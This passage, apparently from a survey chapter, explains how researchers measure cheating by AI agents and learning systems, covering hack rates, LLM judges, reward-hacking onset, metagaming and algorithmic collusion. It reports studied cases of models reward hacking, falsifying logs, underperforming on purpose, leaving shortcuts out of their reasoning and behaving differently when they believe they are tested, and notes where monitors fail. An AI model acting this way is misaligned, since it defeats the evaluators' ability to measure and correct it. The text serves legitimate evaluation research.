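$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%.$$

If an agent cheats in 5% of its games, and the games are independent, about 64% of 20-game runs will include cheating. A tester who counts games would report 5%, and one who counts runs would report 64%. If the games are not independent, the rate per run can't be calculated from the rate per game alone. Suppose an agent plays 100 runs of 20 games each and cheats in 100 of the 2,000 games, which is again 5%. If it cheated in every game of five runs and in no other runs, the rate per run is 5%. If it cheated in exactly one game of every run, the rate per run is 100%.

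Cheating tends to cluster. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, gave language models text games such as Wordle and a simulated file system with planted shortcuts, including a file with the solution, source code with a bug and, in two-player games, a file with the opponent's instructions. A program flags each use of a planted shortcut. In one experiment, models played ten games in a row with memory of the earlier ones. Some needed several games to find the shortcut, but models that had used it once almost always used it again. For such a model, the formula above would overstate the share of runs with cheating.

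Roth and colleagues report the hack rate per run, so a run with hacks in several games counts only once. Each run in their main comparison of 12 models is three games long, and longer runs would give each model more chances to be counted. The samples are also small. Each model has five runs on each of five games with planted bugs, or 25 runs in total, so a single run moves the rate by four points. GPT-5.4's rate of 28% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of 36% are only two runs apart.

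*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) uses a third unit, the *episode*. Human reviewers examined 456 recorded agent runs from three public benchmarks and found 419 episodes of reward hacking in 314 of them. Repeated attempts by the same route count as one episode, while independent routes count separately, so an agent that tries one route fifty times adds fewer episodes than an agent that tries two routes once each. The same recordings can therefore be reported as reward hacking in 69% of runs or as 92 episodes per 100 runs.

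Neither number measures how common reward hacking is. The 456 runs come from a pool of more than 31,000, and they include exploits that people deliberately elicited. From one benchmark, SkillsBench, the reviewers examined 55 runs out of 23,648 and found hacking in 48. A selected sample can't support Zheng and colleagues' claim that the 69% figure "confirms the scale of this problem". Dividing 314 by 31,000 gives about 1%, which is no better an estimate, because the study did not classify the remaining runs.

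To calculate a rate of cheating per run, researchers must also decide how to treat unsuccessful attempts. Zheng and colleagues found that benchmarks differ in whether they count a failed exploit, a minor breach of the rules, or an honest solution that follows an abandoned exploit. They therefore reclassified every run under one set of rules instead of adding up the benchmarks' own labels.

### Wins in the games without cheating

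Testers also want to know how capable a model is when it doesn't cheat. Roth and colleagues measure this by the *hack-free win rate*,

$$P(\text{win}\mid\text{no hack in that game}),$$

which they describe as a measure of a model's ability to solve a task without hacking. The difficulty is that models don't choose at random which games to cheat in. When the researchers made games harder, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, most models cheated more often. The games without cheating are then easier, on average, than the full set.

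Imagine two models with exactly the same skill, each playing 50 easy games and 50 hard ones. Both win 80% of easy games and 20% of hard games when they play honestly, but Model B cheats in 40 of the hard ones:

| | Easy games won honestly | Hard games won honestly | Hack-free win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, never cheats | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Model B, cheats in 40 hard games | 40 of 50 | 2 of 10 | 42 of 60 (70%) |

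Model B looks much more capable because its cheating has removed most of the hard games from its record. The same thing can happen among games of equal difficulty if a model plays honestly at first and cheats only when it is about to lose. A tester could avoid the problem by measuring honest skill on copies of the games with the shortcuts removed.

This selection effect probably doesn't overturn the study's main ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average hack-free win rate, 58.3%, and a hack rate of only 9.5%, so cheating removed few of its games. The effect matters more for a model such as Grok 4.1 Fast, whose average hack rate was 28.5%. If it cheated mostly in hard games, its hack-free win rate of 50.7% is inflated.

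### One model with three time horizons

How evaluators treat cheating can also change their estimate of what a model can do. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

Suppose a model attempts a task 100 times. It succeeds honestly in 40, fails in 30 and passes by cheating in the other 30. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 40%, and the task lies beyond the model's horizon. If the tester discards the attempts in which the model cheated, the rate is 40 out of 70, or 57%, and the task lies within the horizon. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70%.

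In June 2026, METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. The highest estimate is at least 23 times the lowest, and METR considered none of the three robust.

Counting cheating as failure can understate ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task without it. Discarding those attempts brings back the selection effect, and counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Readers therefore need to see how much the estimate changes with the scoring method, as well as a single estimate and a hack rate.

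Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, urge similar caution about an earlier METR report on cheating by leading models. They treat its cases as examples from particular tasks and set-ups, not as estimates of how often such models cheat.

### Cheating that the final code doesn't show

Every rule so far depends on the detector finding the cheating. The program that Roth and colleagues wrote reliably detects the shortcuts they planted, but it can't detect ones they didn't think of. It also flags an agent whenever it reads the solution file, though they acknowledge that an agent may open a file out of curiosity. For less predictable behaviour, testers usually use language models as judges.

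*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested such judges on machine-learning tasks with a known shortcut. An agent receives a table of training data and a public test set, and must write a program that predicts the target values in the test set as accurately as possible. The researchers keep a second, hidden test set in which the shortcut doesn't work, so a solution that does well on the public set and badly on the hidden one has probably used the shortcut.

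There are three kinds of task. In the first, the same sources, such as users or devices, supply records to both the training data and the public test, so an agent can look up part of the answer instead of predicting it. In the second, the training data and the public test contain near-copies of the same records. Both kinds also have a genuine pattern that an honest agent can learn. The third has nothing to learn, because the researchers set every label by a virtual coin flip, so an honest agent should report that it can't do better than 50%.

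Seven agents each attempted 180 tasks, half of them with an added instruction not to rely on such shortcuts. Two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then judged 1,258 runs. On average they classified 57.1% as reward hacking, with large differences between tasks:

| Task | Hack rate (average of both judges) | Agreement between judges | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared sources | 82.5% | 96.7% | 0.89 |
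| Near-copies | 72.5% | 97.6% | 0.94 |
| Nothing to learn | 16.3% | 86.4% | 0.52 |
| All | 57.1% | 93.6% | 0.87 |

*Cohen's kappa* corrects agreement for chance. If the judges agree in a share $p_o$ of cases and would agree in a share $p_e$ by luck, it is

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Correcting for chance agreement matters most in the task with nothing to learn, where one judge flagged 11.7% of runs and the other 21.0%. Judges who flagged those shares at random would agree about 72% of the time, since both would leave most runs unflagged. The two judges agreed on 86.4% of runs, which is only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

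In that task, the hack rate is about 10% (41 of 420 runs) if both judges must flag a run, and about 23% if one judge is enough. For all three tasks together, the rates are 54% and 60%, so the choice makes much less difference.

In all 41 cases, the evidence the judges recorded came from the course of the run, not from anything directly visible in the submitted code. This fits how cheating works in the task. With 100 records, the public test has only 20, so if an agent tries 20 useless models whose errors are independent, the best of them will score about 70% on average by luck alone. That model's code can look ordinary, and only the record of the other attempts shows why the agent chose it. Prasad and colleagues caution that these figures describe the evidence the judges cited, not how likely a human monitor would be to notice the problem.

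Zheng and colleagues describe a task about matching customer records in which the final answer doesn't reveal cheating either. One agent worked from the data it had received and another copied from published answers, and both received full marks. To tell such runs apart, their system uses records from the computers that host the test, such as file access and network use. In 96% of cases, it correctly distinguished runs that used a shortcut from runs that only had one available. A detector given only the transcript did so in 36% of cases.

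### Agreement, opportunity and the judge's instructions

Two judges can agree and both be wrong. Prasad and colleagues compared their judges with 31 human verdicts, deliberately weighted toward difficult cases. The two judges agreed with each other in 23 of the usable cases, and the human reviewer agreed with them in 18 of those. This sample is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary runs, where the judges probably do better. A third model, GLM-5.2, classified 59.5% of all runs as reward hacking, close to the original average. But it had the same evidence and instructions, so it could easily have made the same mistakes.

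The result depends largely on the instructions given to the judges. Agents often read the labels in the public test set and used them to compare candidate models, even though their own instructions forbade it. The judges were told not to count this as reward hacking unless the submitted solution benefited. Counting every forbidden use of the labels would raise the 16.3% rate in the task with nothing to learn.

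Kimi K2.5 had the lowest hack rate of the seven agents, at 20.8%, partly because it had fewer opportunities to cheat. Of its 178 judged runs, 99 recorded no experiments, and its hack rate in the other 79 was 46.8%. The records don't show whether the agent made little effort or the company running the model returned empty responses, but in either case the runs without experiments aren't evidence of honesty.

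Roth and colleagues saw an even more extreme case in Wordle. Two models used the solution file in every run when the instructions told them where it was, and in no run when they had to find it. A hack rate of 0% would have been accurate for these models in most versions of the test, but badly misleading about what they would do when told the file's location.

### Dating the start of cheating

A developer who monitors training also wants to know when cheating begins. This is hard to tell when another language model judges the answers and supplies the reward, because a rising score may mean that the answers are better or that they better fit the judge's biases. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a known bias in the judge to tell the two apart.

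They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to follow instructions and to answer health questions. One judge scored each answer against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. A second judge checked only for a particular feature, such as certain words or explicit self-praise. The training reward was

$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{clean}}+0.5\,b,$$

where $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 otherwise.

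Wang and colleagues use two measures to date the onset of reward hacking. The first is the *reward gap*, the average difference between the biased and the clean score. If 40% of answers get a bonus of 0.5, for example, the gap is 0.2. The second is the share of high-scoring answers that contain the shortcut. Onset is the first training step at which both measures, after smoothing, have reached their thresholds.

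Either measure could mislead on its own. The feature used as a shortcut might be common among high-scoring answers only because good answers tend to contain it, even if it is rare overall. The gap might grow because the feature is spreading among poor answers, which wouldn't show that it helps an answer reach the top. When both measures are high, the feature is affecting the reward and is common among the answers that score best.

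The thresholds are still a choice, so the researchers used 12 pairs of them. They took the step that came up most often as the date of onset and reported the earliest and latest steps as an interval. Of eight combinations of task and bias, six led to reward hacking, with onsets from step 68 to step 478. Here are the three for instruction following:

| Planted bias | Onset (training step) | Interval | Odds ratio |
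|---|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| A particular format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The date for self-praise is quite precise, but the date for format depends heavily on the thresholds, and its interval is 142 steps wide. The last column helps explain the order in which the features spread. It compares how common each feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means that successful answers were less likely to contain the feature. Features associated with success spread sooner, possibly because training reinforced them along with the successful answers.

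Neither measure tracks whether the answers are getting worse. The paper defines reward hacking as growing exploitation of the judge's bias while true quality stalls or falls, but a run could pass both thresholds while its clean score was still rising. In the six runs where hacking took hold, the clean score levelled off or declined, so the dates for those runs are reasonable. The method also requires knowing the bias and having a clean score for comparison. Developers have neither in ordinary training, so Wang and colleagues offer their set-up as a way to test other detectors.

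### Shortcuts that the written reasoning leaves out

A monitor can search a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating, but this works only if the reasoning mentions the shortcut. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answers to test questions and looked at cases where a model used the hint. The share of these cases in which the written reasoning mentioned the hint was often below 20%, and it did not rise when training made models use hints more often.

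A monitor that relies on such mentions can therefore rank models wrongly. Suppose one model uses shortcuts in 50% of its answers and mentions them in 10% of those cases, while another uses them in 10% of its answers and mentions them in 80% of those cases. The monitor would flag 5% of the first model's answers and 8% of the second's, although the first cheats five times as often.

BAITBENCH gives a more favourable picture, but the result depends on what counts as a mention. In 404 of the 681 runs that both judges flagged (59%), the agent wrote something that named the shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid. Prasad and colleagues also report that 92% of the flagged runs showed some sign of awareness, but this includes 225 runs in which the agent made only general remarks about overfitting (fitting the available data too closely) or about whether its results would hold on new data.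 A careful agent might make the same remarks about an honest solution.

What agents write can also change while their behaviour stays the same. The added instruction not to use shortcuts lowered the hack rate by only 6.2 percentage points. But in matched pairs where an agent cheated both with and without the instruction, agents were more candid about their solutions when they had it. The share that explicitly questioned the method rose from 9.7% to 26.5%, and the share that presented the shortcut as a success fell from 55.5% to 36.6%. Penalising a model for reasoning that a monitor flags can instead make it less candid, which lowers the number of flags without ending the behaviour.

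### Models that reason about the grader

Even a perfect detector measures only how a model behaves during a test, and models sometimes reason about being tested. OpenAI studied this in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), using scenarios from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. *Metagaming* here means reasoning about rewards, graders or monitors that are not part of the scenario's story. For example, a model may consider whether hidden checks will run after it submits its work.

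The researchers followed OpenAI's o3 model through a stage of training that aimed only to improve its abilities. In misconduct tests that were not part of the training, the share of cases in which the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the wider growth of metagaming. In one scenario, where the model could falsify a log, metagaming became steadily more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

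After this stage, o3 went through safety training before its release. The results in two scenarios moved in opposite directions:

| Scenario | Metagaming before safety training | Metagaming at release | Misconduct before safety training | Misconduct at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Underperforming on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

The log scenario looks like a success, but OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for the right reasons or still reasons about graders without writing it down. If its good behaviour depends on believing that someone is checking, it could behave worse when it believes nobody is. A misconduct rate of 0.7% in the test would then underestimate the rate in unmonitored use.

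A fixed list of warning words would have tracked the change poorly. As training went on, o3 increasingly used terms such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever or whatever might be judging it, and the researchers had to read many transcripts to notice. They also found metagaming in real use, in about 0.01% of conversations with OpenAI's coding agent and about 0.03% of the replies they sampled from ChatGPT. These rates aren't directly comparable, because one conversation can contain many replies and the rates come from different models.

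### Forecasting from real conversations

One way around recognisable tests is to use conversations that weren't tests. Williams and colleagues call their version *deployment simulation*. They take real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. A grading model then checks the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour. The rate of misbehaviour in these replies is the forecast for the new model. After release, the same grading model checks real conversations to see how accurate the forecast was.

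The simulated conversations were much harder to recognise as tests. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of those from each conventional test as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled were from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

The forecasts usually predicted the direction of large changes correctly. Williams and colleagues looked at types of forbidden content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted a rise or a fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Across all the kinds of misbehaviour they tracked, the simulation's accuracy for large changes was 84%.

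The simulation did less well against a very simple baseline, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model. The simulation was closer for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and its average error was no lower. Among the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer for 8. Forecasts are most useful when rates change this much, but a developer can't know before release which rates will have changed.

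The worst forecast, for calculator hacking, was 21 times too low. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

Such a copy is hardest to build for agents that use tools, because the result of a tool call depends on files and services outside the conversation. In an experiment with coding agents, one model imitated the tools, and a second model judged which of two transcripts was real. Without extra help for the imitating model, the judge mistook the imitation for the real transcript in only 11.6% of comparisons. With access to the original transcript, a matching copy of the code and other aids, this rose to 49.5%, close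 to the 50% expected if the judge were guessing.

Outsiders can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll tested forecasts from WildChat, the source of the public conversations they replayed through GPT-5.1. On average, the forecasts were within a factor of about three of the real rates. But for six kinds of misbehaviour linked to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat conversations are mostly short, and about two-thirds of the sample had at most two user messages. Forecasts from WildChat are therefore least reliable for the kind of cheating that benchmarks like BAITBENCH test for.

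All of these comparisons measure a forecast against a later count by the same graders. If the graders miss some kind of cheating before release, they will probably miss it afterwards too, and the forecast can look accurate even when both rates are far too low. Williams and colleagues note that detecting deception often depends on reasoning that reveals the model's intent, so graders can also miss shortcuts that models leave out of their reasoning.

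A simulation can miss rare failures even if its grader is perfect. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 90% chance of containing no cases. A count of zero in 100,000 independent conversations is compatible with a true rate as high as about 3 in 100,000, the rate at which the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one case. At that rate, 100 million conversations would include about 3,000 cases.

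## How can an agent's strategy be identified when counts cannot settle it?

When two strategies would produce the same behaviour in every condition a tester has tried, recording more of that behaviour won't distinguish them. The tester has to find a condition in which they would produce different behaviour (in the prisoner's dilemma, a single defection was enough), or look at something other than totals, such as the order of events or the agent's internal workings.

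### Changing the price of honesty

A model that cheats at a game it can't win may be trying to get points, or it may see cheating as the only way to do what the user asked. The number of times it cheats fits both explanations. Gerson and Aditya, in a report on the Alignment Forum (a site for AI safety research), gave models an honest way to win and varied how much they had to give up to use it.

The main game was tic-tac-toe on a six-by-six board, with four in a row to win. The model gained 10 points for a win and lost 1 for a draw or a loss. It played against a strong program and could tamper with the game by typing commands on the computer that ran it. It could also ask for the best next move, with a fixed penalty per hint. Before the scored game, each model read the game's code and played a practice game, which it normally lost, so it had a chance to learn about the loopholes and the opponent's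 strength.

Gerson and Aditya ran the game 20 times at each hint penalty and recorded whether the model asked for a hint or tried to cheat first. As the penalty rose, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro chose hints less often and cheated more often, roughly linearly. The same happened in a chess version. When each hint deducted 11 points, the models almost never asked for one. At that penalty, a win with one hint scores $10-11=-1$, the same as a loss.

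This rules out a model that cheats only when it can't win honestly, since the models also cheated when the deduction for a hint still left an honest win with a positive score. It also rules out a model that cares only about points and is sure its cheating will work. Such a model would expect 10 points from cheating and fewer with a hint, so it would cheat whatever the deduction. Gerson and Aditya mention a bias against cheating as a possible reason, but leave the question open.

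Doubt about whether cheating will succeed would explain the pattern equally well. Suppose a model expects cheating to work with probability $q$, and expects one hint to secure a win worth $W$ points. The hint is the better choice if its price $h$ satisfies

$$h<(W+1)(1-q).$$

With $W=10$ and $q=0.5$, the doubtful model's limit is 5.5 points. A reluctant model, which is certain of success but treats cheating as equivalent to losing 5.5 points, would switch at the same price. Raising the reward for a win to 20 points would distinguish the two, because the doubtful model's limit would rise to 10.5 while the reluctant model's would stay at 5.5.

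Offering hints as an honest alternative to cheating also revealed differences between models that the hack rate alone had hidden. Without hints, each model cheated in nearly all runs or in almost none. With hints available in tic-tac-toe, Gemini 3 Pro cheated most readily at every price and GPT-5 least. But the method needs models that respond sensibly to prices, and three weaker models, including o3-mini, often bought hints even at 11 points. The samples are also small, and with 20 runs, a share near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

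The main measure, hints as a share of hints and cheating combined, can also mislead. Both o3 and GPT-5 asked for hints and cheated more often after losing the practice game than after winning it. If hints rose from 5% to 60% of runs and cheating from 20% to 30%, the share of hints would rise from 20% to 67%, and the model would look more honest while cheating more. Merely telling o3 that it had lost a practice game had little effect, so a tester who changed only the description might wrongly conclude that difficulty doesn't matter.

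Gerson and Aditya also looked for the step at which a run turns towards cheating. In runs where o3 cheated, it had often tried to read the opponent's source code, but always failed. A count of these attempts would show only a correlation, so they restarted runs 20 times from just before a step and 20 times from just after it, and compared the outcomes. In the four o3 runs they tested, trying to read the code made cheating more likely, and going straight to the practice game made a hint more likely. It is unclear whether the attempt itself or the reasoning that came with it mattered. For GPT-5, they found no clear turning point.

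### Moving the cue

Trade-offs help show what an agent will give up for something else. To learn which feature of the environment the agent follows, the tester can move that feature. Langosco, Koch and colleagues did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to a coin. Only the coin gives reward, and in training it was always at the right end of the level. An agent that seeks coins and an agent that runs to the end would therefore collect the same number of coins during training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles.

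That rules out an agent that heads for the coin wherever it is, but leaves open whether the agent runs to the right, heads for the final wall or follows something else. Some agents hit the coin by accident because it was in their path, so even the count after the move needs a baseline.

A second experiment involves key pick-ups, the kind of count that the DoorKey example started with. Agents were rewarded for opening chests, and each chest took a key. Chests outnumbered keys in training, so an agent could use every key it found, and its pick-ups looked like steps towards opening chests. When keys outnumbered chests, the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for.

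Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in as few as 2% of training levels made the failure considerably less common. Later work tried to avoid relying on training levels that happened to include such variety. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), Armstrong and colleagues presented an agent that handles the moved coin without any new reward information. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues trained agents on the levels where they fell furthest short of the best possible result. In grid worlds, this made the agents more likely to keep to the intended goal than training on randomly chosen levels did, though not in every case.

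All these experiments move a cue that someone already suspects. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) automates part of the search for such cues. Its program alters a game state as little as possible so that the agent should choose a different action. In one example from Pacman, the agent doesn't take the shortest path to a pill. It may be avoiding a ghost, or it may not recognise the path. In the altered picture the ghost is gone and the agent takes the shortest path, which suggests it was avoiding the ghost. Because the program generates the altered picture, a tester still has to confirm that the game could produce that state and that the agent really acts differently when it sees it.

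### Fitting a list of strategies

In a repeated game, the agent's own moves may be enough to identify its strategy if the tester uses their order. Economists face the same problem with human players, and Dal Bó and Fréchette introduced a widely used solution in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011). They start with a list of candidate strategies, such as "always defect" and tit for tat. For each player $i$ and candidate $k$, they work out what the candidate would have done at each move, given the play so far, and count the player's moves that match.

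Let $m_{ik}$ be the number of matches among the player's $n_i$ moves. Each player follows one candidate throughout but carries out its intended move only with probability $\beta$. If $\phi_k$ is the share of players who follow candidate $k$, the log-likelihood of all the data is

$$\ln L=\sum_i\ln\Bigl[\sum_k\phi_k\,\beta^{\,m_{ik}}(1-\beta)^{\,n_i-m_{ik}}\Bigr].$$

A computer finds the shares and the value of $\beta$ that make this as large as possible. The evidence builds up quickly. If 19 of a player's 20 moves match tit for tat and 16 match "always cooperate", then with $\beta=0.95$ the three additional matches favour tit for tat by a factor of $(0.95/0.05)^3=6{,}859$. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiments, "always defect" and tit for tat accounted for most of the human play.

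In *Nicer Than Humans*, a 2025 conference paper, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello used the method on language models, along with simpler measures such as how readily a model forgives. Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 each played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against opponents that defected at random, at rates the researchers set. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people typically do and were especially forgiving when the opponent defected less than 30% of the time. Llama 3 was uncooperative unless the opponent always cooperated. These models are old, so the findings are mainly useful as a demonstration of the method.

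Random opponents help because they put the model in many different situations. Against an opponent that always cooperates, the likelihood couldn't separate tit for tat from "always cooperate", so the computer would divide players between them arbitrarily. But random opponents don't react to the model, so a strategy of influencing its partner can't work against them.

If the true strategy is missing from the list, its share goes to whichever candidates resemble it most. A low $\beta$ is a sign that it may be missing. With two possible moves, a value of 0.5 means the candidates predict the moves no better than a coin flip.

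### Getting candidates from event sequences

Candidates could instead come from the recordings. *Strategy Extraction in Single-agent Games* (Vadakattu, Blom and Pearce, 2023) defines a strategy as a partial sequence of events that leads to an event of interest, such as killing a ghost in Pacman. This definition is narrower than the one used so far because it leaves out what the agent responds to.

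Their program collects recordings of a trained agent that end in the event, and recordings of a random agent in which the event never happens. It trims the random agent's recordings to similar lengths where necessary. It then scores every other event by the share of successful recordings that contain it, minus the share of the random agent's recordings that do. If the agent collects a power-up in all the successful recordings and the random agent does so in 20% of its recordings, the score is 0.8. The program drops events that score below 0.1, which removes those that are not much more common than chance would produce. Finally, it compares pairs of successful recordings with an algorithm that biologists use to align DNA, and keeps the events that appear in both in the same order.

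The researchers repeated the whole procedure 50 times with 100 recordings of each kind. In Pacman, it found "collect power-up, kill a ghost" every time. A game with monsters, weapons, a key and a door gave more doubtful results:

| Event of interest | Extracted sequence | Runs that found it |
|---|---|---|
| Kill a monster | Collect gun, kill a monster | 98% |
| Kill a monster | Collect key, kill a monster | 88% |
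| Unlock the door | Collect key, unlock the door | 68% |
| Unlock the door | Collect sword, collect key, kill a monster, unlock the door (first three in any order) | 100% |

A key doesn't help kill a monster. It appears in the second row because the agent earns points for both, so it tends to collect keys and kill monsters. Comparing a trained agent with a random one makes such errors more likely, because the trained agent does more of everything that earns points, whether or not it contributes to the event of interest. The percentages also show how often the program found a sequence, not how often the agent used it.

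Vadakattu and colleagues say the alignment method finds useful causal information, but co-occurrence can't establish causation. The extracted sequences are better treated as hypotheses to test by experiment. To test the second row, one could remove the key from the level and see whether the agent still kills monsters.

### Forcing a price cut

The best-known experiment of this kind is in the economics paper *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020). Two simulated firms repeatedly choose among 15 prices. The competitive price, at which neither firm could gain in a single round by changing only its own price, is about 1.47. A monopolist would charge about 1.92. Each firm uses Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of the estimated value of every price in every state. A state is the pair of prices the firms chose in the previous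 round, so there are $15\times15=225$ states.

The algorithms learned to charge high prices without communicating. On average, they earned 85% of the extra profit a monopoly would bring. Economists don't call high prices collusion unless each firm keeps its price high because the others would punish a cut. Prices could also stay high because neither algorithm has learned that a cut would be profitable.

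Calvano and colleagues therefore waited until learning had finished, forced one algorithm to cut its price for one round, and let both continue. Across 1,000 sessions, the rival typically responded by cutting its own price, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54. In most cases, both prices returned to their earlier levels after 5–7 rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, so the algorithms had not simply overlooked a profitable one-round cut.

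Two further results suggested punishment. When the algorithms gave future profits little weight, so that later punishment mattered less, the profit gain fell to 16%. After a small forced price cut, both prices first fell below the forced price. The paper argues that this would be hard to explain if the system were only returning to its resting point.

### The dispute over punishment

Critics reply that high prices can come from incomplete learning. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews work that traces them to too little exploration, the learning rule itself, or whether an algorithm also learns from the payoffs of prices it didn't choose. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that even simple programs that estimate demand and set the best price for that estimate can reach high prices without any logic for punishment. *Artificial Collusion*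 finds that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria, but only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective.

The original team, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, has conceded part of this. In *Algorithmic collusion* (2023), they accept that algorithms sometimes reach high prices where collusion is impossible, and call such cases spurious. But in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (2021), they had already reaffirmed that algorithms which explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies.

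Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 new pairs in the same market and repeated the test with learning switched off. They found the same pattern. The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and the forced cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. On average it gained 0.035 in the first round and lost 0.208 afterwards. They then added tests that the original study had not run in this form:

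| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Force a price *rise* | The rival cut its price in 960 of 1,024 pairs |
| Pair agents from different training runs | Average price fell from 67% to 13% of the way between competitive and monopoly prices |
| Play against a program that punishes one cut for ever | 77% of agents undercut it within four rounds |
| Calculate the best possible plan against the trained partner | It raised profit by 17.5% on average |

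The first result is weaker than it looks, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge, because a rule could punish every departure from the usual price. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) cites a related finding that algorithms punish price rises even when they have learned prices below the competitive level, where it is unclear what the punishment would protect.

The audit calls a different result pivotal. In 89% of pairs, all 225 states eventually lead back to the same prices, so prices would return after any disturbance. But Calvano and colleagues had reported the same property in 92% of their sessions and taken it as evidence that the algorithms restart cooperation. A strategy that punishes briefly and then forgives would also return from every state, so this property doesn't favour either side.

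The last row of the table is the strongest evidence against effective punishment because it directly measures whether an agent gains by cheating. The forced cheater returns to its old policy after one round, but a plan that keeps adapting to what the rival does usually beat the learned policy. Both agents were already playing their best response in only one of the 1,024 pairs.

Calvano and colleagues reported mutual best responses along the usual path of play in about half of their sessions. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check considered only one change at a time, on the usual path. That could reconcile the results, since a series of changes can be profitable even if no single change is. However, Calvano and colleagues describe their benchmark as the best response to the rival's final strategy, so this explanation is a conjecture. Training may also explain part of the gap.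 In the audit, when five pairs trained until their behaviour stabilised, as in the original, the best plan gained 10.4%.

Both sides agree that the high prices are real and that a single price cut usually doesn't pay. The audit makes a good case that Q-learning in this market learns nothing that would deter a well-planned deviation, but it doesn't establish what other algorithms learn. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that a more advanced class of algorithms reached collusive prices with mutual best responses in a subset of runs, and did so much faster than Q-learning.

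### Looking inside the agent

The audit could calculate the best plan because it had each agent's complete table. The tables also suggest why the agents missed better plans. As exploration faded, training kept returning to the same few states, and entries for other states kept their starting values or reflected only a handful of tries. On this account, the agents don't cut their prices because they never learned what would follow. (Calvano and colleagues estimate about 20 random tries per entry in their own main experiment, so the explanation may fit their agents less well.)

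Internal estimates can also correct a favourable reading of behaviour. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, trained an agent for a small strategy game with six kinds of reward, such as points for destroying enemy forts and penalties for damaging friendly ones. A separate network predicted each kind, and the agent chose the action with the highest sum:

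$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{c}Q_c(s,a).$$

The agent often predicted heavy penalties for friendly damage even when it was attacking an enemy. Anderson and colleagues traced this to training, in which the agent learned its estimates while still taking some actions at random. A count of its attacks on friendly units would instead suggest that it had learned to value targets correctly, because it appeared to attack them only when it had no other option.

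Researchers showed the agent's play to 124 people who were not AI specialists, about half of whom also saw the agent's separate predictions. Only eight people pointed out the error, and all eight had seen the predictions. So the predictions were necessary in practice, but most people who saw them still missed the error. The agent also has to be designed from the start to make these predictions.

Most large networks have no such labels, so researchers have to find the relevant parts themselves. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues did so in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), using a mouse agent that had trained with cheese always near the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent often still walks to that corner, as if it ignored the cheese. But the researchers found eleven channels that track where the cheese is, and they could partly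 steer the agent by editing them. They concluded that the network pursues several goals depending on the situation, which is a different strategy from "go to the corner".

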